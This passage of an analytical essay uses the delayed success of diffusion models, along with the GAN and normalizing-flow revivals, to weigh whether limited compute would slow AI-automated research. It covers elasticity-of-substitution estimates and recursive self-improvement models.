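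Research on diffusion models and score matching was never completely separate. The 2015 paper cites score matching, and Vincent knew both subjects. Lai says everything fell into place in late 2020, when Yang Song and colleagues put both methods into one framework, but DDPM's good images were already out by then. To get those images, somebody only had to try the equal weighting from score matching in a diffusion model with a good network. Researchers would not have got that idea from having more compute, although a large enough search over loss weights, judged by image quality, might have found the weighting by accident.

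Slow sampling is the one obstacle that faster hardware would have reduced directly, and it probably encouraged the short chains of 2017. But DDPM's reviewers praised the paper despite complaining about its slow sampling, so the field could accept this flaw once the images were good enough.

The remaining possibility is that hardly anyone believed the images could be good. The first reviewer's description of an intriguing idea without results fits this, as does the suspicion of memorisation. Ho did not foresee how far the method would go either, telling the magazine, "I'm not going to pretend I saw all this coming." Low expectations persist because nobody produces the evidence that would change them. Cheaper compute would have made a doubtful project easier for a small university group to justify in 2015. It would have made much less difference at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose researchers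 knew of the method by 2016 and could easily have afforded a training run the size of DDPM's.

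## What the case shows about compute as a limit on AI research

The largest laboratories already had enough compute to revive diffusion models, and forecasters want to know how often existing compute is enough for advances in AI research generally.

### The bottleneck argument

The diffusion case seems to contradict the argument that automating AI researchers without adding compute would speed up progress only a little. On this view, progress depends on new methods, and testing them means training models, which takes compute. If a laboratory with 100 researchers added AI systems that did the work of another 900 but bought no more chips, it would have ten times as many ideas but could run no more tests. Progress would then speed up only if the extra labour helped the laboratory choose better ideas to test.

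The usual reply is that labour can replace some compute. Researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, test ideas on small models and stop unpromising runs early. Whitfill and Wu (2025) set out both positions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They ask whether AI systems could improve AI at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of hardware, and find that the answer depends heavily on how well labour and compute can replace each other.

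Economists measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If wages double relative to that price, a laboratory with σ = 2 uses four times as much compute per researcher, while one with σ = 0 uses the same amount as before.

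When σ is 0, every experiment needs one researcher and one machine, so ten machines allow only ten experiments, whether there are ten researchers or 100. When σ is infinite, a researcher can do a machine's work by thinking. If each researcher and each machine then produces one result a week, ten researchers with ten machines produce 20 results a week, and 100 researchers with ten machines produce 110.

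Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula that covers both extremes and everything between them:

F = [ γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, K the compute for research, L the labour, and γ the weight on compute. The table shows how much F grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed. It assumes equal weights and starts from K = L = 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
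|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| infinite | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling, though that ceiling can be very high. Unlimited labour only doubles research effort at σ = 0.5, but multiplies it by 512 at σ = 0.9.

Whitfill and Wu assume that the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ · F^λ, where F is research effort. The exponent φ describes how earlier improvements affect later ones, and λ allows for wasted effort when many people work in parallel. If σ is above 1, growth on fixed hardware becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, F eventually stops growing, so explosive growth requires φ alone to exceed 1. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without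 AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's compute per employee with the ratio of its wages to the rental price of GPUs. Compute had become much cheaper relative to labour, and the companies had bought much more of it per employee. This gave σ = 2.58, which means that compute and labour are good substitutes.

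They then assumed instead that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models, so each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. Counting experiments of that size instead of raw compute gave σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

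The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. They warn that this effectively holds the number of large experiments constant, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, since a different way of calculating compute prices lowered it to 0.89. That value is below 1, but the table suggests the ceiling on research effort would still be far off.

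Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this evidence inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors. They calculate, without needing σ, how much more productive AI research must become for each gain in AI capability before progress can accelerate without more people or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

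The calculation multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1. The first is the return to research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues set at about 1 because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the gain in research effort from one more index point, which nobody has measured well. The third is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, about 6.5. For progress to accelerate, the second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each index point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

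Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has recently been about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup from using Claude, and the company's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Dividing the logarithm of the speedup by those points gives ln 4 / 16, or 0.087 per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold, but the gain per point also seems to be rising.

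Compute could still become the limit later. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and other work outside final training runs. Human labour can also become the limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a case where some research tasks still need humans, which limits research capacity even with unlimited compute. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, research capacity can't exceed 100 times what the human labour provides alone.

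### Whether small experiments give the right answer

The two estimates of σ differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how large an experiment has to be. If a small model reliably shows which method is better, a laboratory can test many ideas on a fixed amount of hardware. Studies of language models offer some evidence on whether small models can do this.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. (This is Anson Ho, not Jonathan Ho of DDPM.) They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain over the period, but that growth in compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

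Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same result. On small models, all the changes they tested gave a combined 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

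Most of the missing progress seems to come from changes that help more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the earlier recurrent networks, at several sizes up to 29 million parameters. A modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extend the trend to 2023 levels of compute and attribute a 352-fold efficiency gain to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. Balancing model size and training data better adds a factor of 3.7.

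Those two changes account for 88% of the progress Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The reconstructed progress totals 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000-fold. The reconstruction also extrapolates from very small models across several orders of magnitude, and better-tuned LSTMs could narrow the gap. Still, the result suggests that a lack of compute may keep researchers from noticing a major advance as well as from using it.

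*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts advances by whether their benefits depend on scale. The compute-dependent group includes the Transformer, with an estimated 20- to 50-fold gain, and mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each word, with a 7- to 11-fold gain. The compute-independent group includes layer normalisation, which stabilises a network's internal values, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order. Each gives about a 1.7-fold gain.

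They also tested several changes on two small language models. A value below 1 means that the change wasted compute.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster attention program | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

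Anyone who tested sparse attention, which links each word to only some of the others, on just the smaller model would have rejected it, but on the larger model it was almost as good as full attention. The changes labelled compute-independent lost some of their advantage on the larger model, so they are not cleanly separate from the compute-dependent ones. The two models are too close in size to show how either trend would continue.

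In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute for the experiments in the original papers. About half used no more compute than training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and nine used a negligible amount. But among the rest, the compute used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett notes that his totals leave out unpublished failures and the earlier research behind each innovation.

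### Where diffusion fits

Neither Whitfill and Wu nor Cunningham and colleagues discuss diffusion models, and the other experiments and catalogues cover only language models. Researchers can still apply their methods to diffusion using published figures.

By Barnett's method of counting, DDPM took an ordinary amount of compute for an innovation. The six entries in its ablation would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if every run went to full length, compared with the 4 × 10¹⁹ he gives for the paper that introduced the Transformer. Adding DDPM's four main runs on 256-by-256 images brings the total to about 5.8 × 10²⁰, close to his figure for FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. Only about 4% of that total went into the experiments that identified the better loss, and the rest went into showing that the method worked on large images.

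The new loss also passes the test that sparse attention failed. In Nichol and Dhariwal's ImageNet experiments, training for 200,000 iterations with the simplified loss plus the bound at a small weight gave a better FID than 1.5 million iterations with the full bound, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 7.5. A researcher with a small budget would have correctly concluded that the new loss was better.

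This gain depends on the measure of quality. Training on the full bound reached 3.57 bits per dimension after 200,000 iterations, while training on the combined loss took 1.5 million iterations to match it, so by that measure the change required 7.5 times as much compute.

Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a factor x for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at 1/1,000 of full size is reliable, x is 1,000. DDPM's CIFAR-10 run used 1/61 of the compute of its bedroom run, so for the choice of loss, x was around 61 or higher. This is the strongest part of the case against a compute bottleneck, because researchers could settle the important question of which loss to use with a small experiment, and the result held for larger images.

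Small tests would have been less reliable for other choices in diffusion. Noise prediction with Li and He's plain Transformer worked on small images but failed on large ones, and guidance lowered FID by a larger proportion on larger images. A test on small images would therefore have overstated how well noise prediction worked with that Transformer and understated the benefit of guidance.

### What a successful case leaves out

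Diffusion is famous because it succeeded, which makes it a biased example. Suppose there are 20 neglected methods. Ten lack a simple idea, and ten need a thousand times more compute than anyone has. Over five years, researchers find the missing idea for two of the first ten, and the other 18 methods stay neglected. A historian who studied only the two revivals would conclude that the obstacle is always a missing idea, even though a lack of compute held back half of the original 20.

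The same selection affects Barnett's catalogue, since it includes only innovations that developers adopted. Methods that do badly on small models but well on large ones are especially likely to be missing, because researchers tend to abandon them after the first test. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that such algorithms exist. Nobody can count them from the published record, so a list of successes that needed little compute can't establish what share of all possible advances need little compute.

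The evidence also comes from small images, which are unusually convenient for small experiments. A 32-by-32 picture has objects, colours and backgrounds, and a researcher can see within minutes of sampling whether a model has learned them. Many abilities that matter in language models, such as writing a long program that works, hardly appear in very small models. If neither of two methods produces an ability at that scale, testing for it can't show which method is better.

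Compute also grew between 2015 and 2020. At the 4.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, the compute used to train AI models rises about 1,600-fold in five years. Other projects developed most of the parts of DDPM's network during the same period. The case therefore can't show what would have happened on 2015 hardware, which is the situation the bottleneck argument describes.

Those five years also took a lot of labour, and several groups worked on closely related methods without finding the combination that worked. More labour might have shortened the delay, since a larger group would probably have tried that combination, which would favour a high σ. But the large laboratories already had plenty of skilled researchers and assigned them to other methods. Automated researchers would speed up such discoveries only if they, or the people directing them, put some of their effort into methods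 that looked unpromising.

Whether AI systems are good at this kind of discovery is a separate question. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. Dropping the weights from DDPM's loss is easy to code and test, so an agent judging images by FID could well have found that change, but it was harder to decide in 2017 that diffusion deserved the effort.

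Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about the evidence for a bottleneck. Researchers may have found so many algorithms that need scale because growing compute made those algorithms worth looking for. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. DDPM's CIFAR-10 result fits that pattern.

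### GANs and flows

Two of diffusion's old rivals lost ground after 2021 as diffusion spread, but researchers have since revived both with redesigns. These revivals give some idea of how typical the diffusion case is.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, began with the loss. An ordinary discriminator separates real from generated images with a single boundary, and a generator can satisfy it by pushing all its images just across, even if they look alike. The new loss compares each generated image with a real one:

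E [ f( D(G(z)) − D(x) ) ], with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

Here x is a real image, G(z) a generated one and D the discriminator's score. The generator is trained to minimize this quantity and the discriminator to maximize it. Two added penalties keep the discriminator's gradient small on real and on generated images. Other researchers had already published the comparison and the penalties. Huang and colleagues combined them and proved that training converges if it starts close enough to the solution.

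On a test set with 1,000 kinds of image, a GAN trained with the new loss and both penalties produced all 1,000, while one trained with the ordinary GAN loss and the same penalties produced 693. Training failed with either loss when the only penalty was the one on real images.

Huang and colleagues then removed StyleGAN2's special features, applied the new loss and modernised the network in stages. The table gives FID on 256-by-256 photographs of faces.

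| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
| + new loss | 11.65 |
| + residual blocks | 9.95 |
| + grouped convolutions and wider blocks | 7.05 |

The loss accounts for 15% of the improvement from the stripped version to the final one, and the network accounts for 85%. Every version trained on the same number of real images and had roughly 20 to 25 million parameters in each of its two networks, so neither longer training nor a much larger model can explain the gain. After full training, the new GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

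The 15% understates what the new GAN loss contributed, because its stability let Huang and colleagues drop the tricks that had kept StyleGAN2 stable and replace the old network. As in DDPM, the objective and the architecture depended on each other. But the new loss had a far smaller effect on its own than the change of objective did in DDPM's ablation, where dropping the variational bound's weights cut FID from 13.51 to 3.17 with the network and its noise target unchanged.

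For flows, the objective stayed the same. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, trained a model called TarFlow to maximise the exact probability of its training images, as earlier flows did. A flow f turns an image x into noise, and the loss is

½ ‖ f(x) ‖² − log | det( ∂f/∂x ) |

The first term pulls the result toward zero, where Gaussian noise is most probable. The second stops the flow from squeezing different images together. The determinant is usually hard to compute for a flexible network, which is why flow designs had been so restricted.

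TarFlow cuts the image into patches and changes each one using only the patches before it:

zᵢ = ( xᵢ − μᵢ ) · exp( −αᵢ )

A Transformer computes the shift μᵢ and the scale αᵢ from the earlier patches. Because no patch depends on later ones, the matrix of derivatives is triangular, and the log determinant is minus the sum of the α values. The Transformer can therefore be of any size and complexity. The model stacks several of these stages, reversing the order of the patches each time.

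With this network, Zhai and colleagues scored below 3 bits per dimension on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, which no earlier model had done. The gain came from the Transformer and the compute used to train it, not from a new objective, but the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Zhai and colleagues suspect that flows had lagged largely because they had no architecture that trained stably at scale.

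Besides the network, good-looking samples required changes to training and sampling. Zhai and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, or roughly six colour levels. Earlier flows had used uniform noise more than twenty times weaker. Zhai's team then removed the noise from finished samples with a formula based on the score, and adapted classifier-free guidance from diffusion. *The Coupling Within* (2026) credits TarFlow's success to the Transformer and the added noise. The noise has much the same effect as the reweighted diffusion loss, which over much of the chain also amounts to training on slightly noisy photographs.

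Zhai and colleagues compare their aim with what DDPM did for diffusion, and *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, credits TarFlow with renewing interest in flows. The comparison is only partly right, because DDPM's largest measured gain came from its objective, whereas the GAN and the flow owe more to networks that other researchers had developed for classifying images and processing language. Both revivals succeeded, as diffusion did, so they have the same selection problem.

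These results suggest that a laboratory with many automated researchers and no new chips could work through older methods and rebuild them with the best available networks, and that small tests would often show which rebuilds were worth continuing. Finding the next important network might be harder. In Gundlach and colleagues' smallest runs, the modern Transformer already had about an eightfold advantage, so a small test would have shown that it was better, but not that its advantage would grow into the hundreds.
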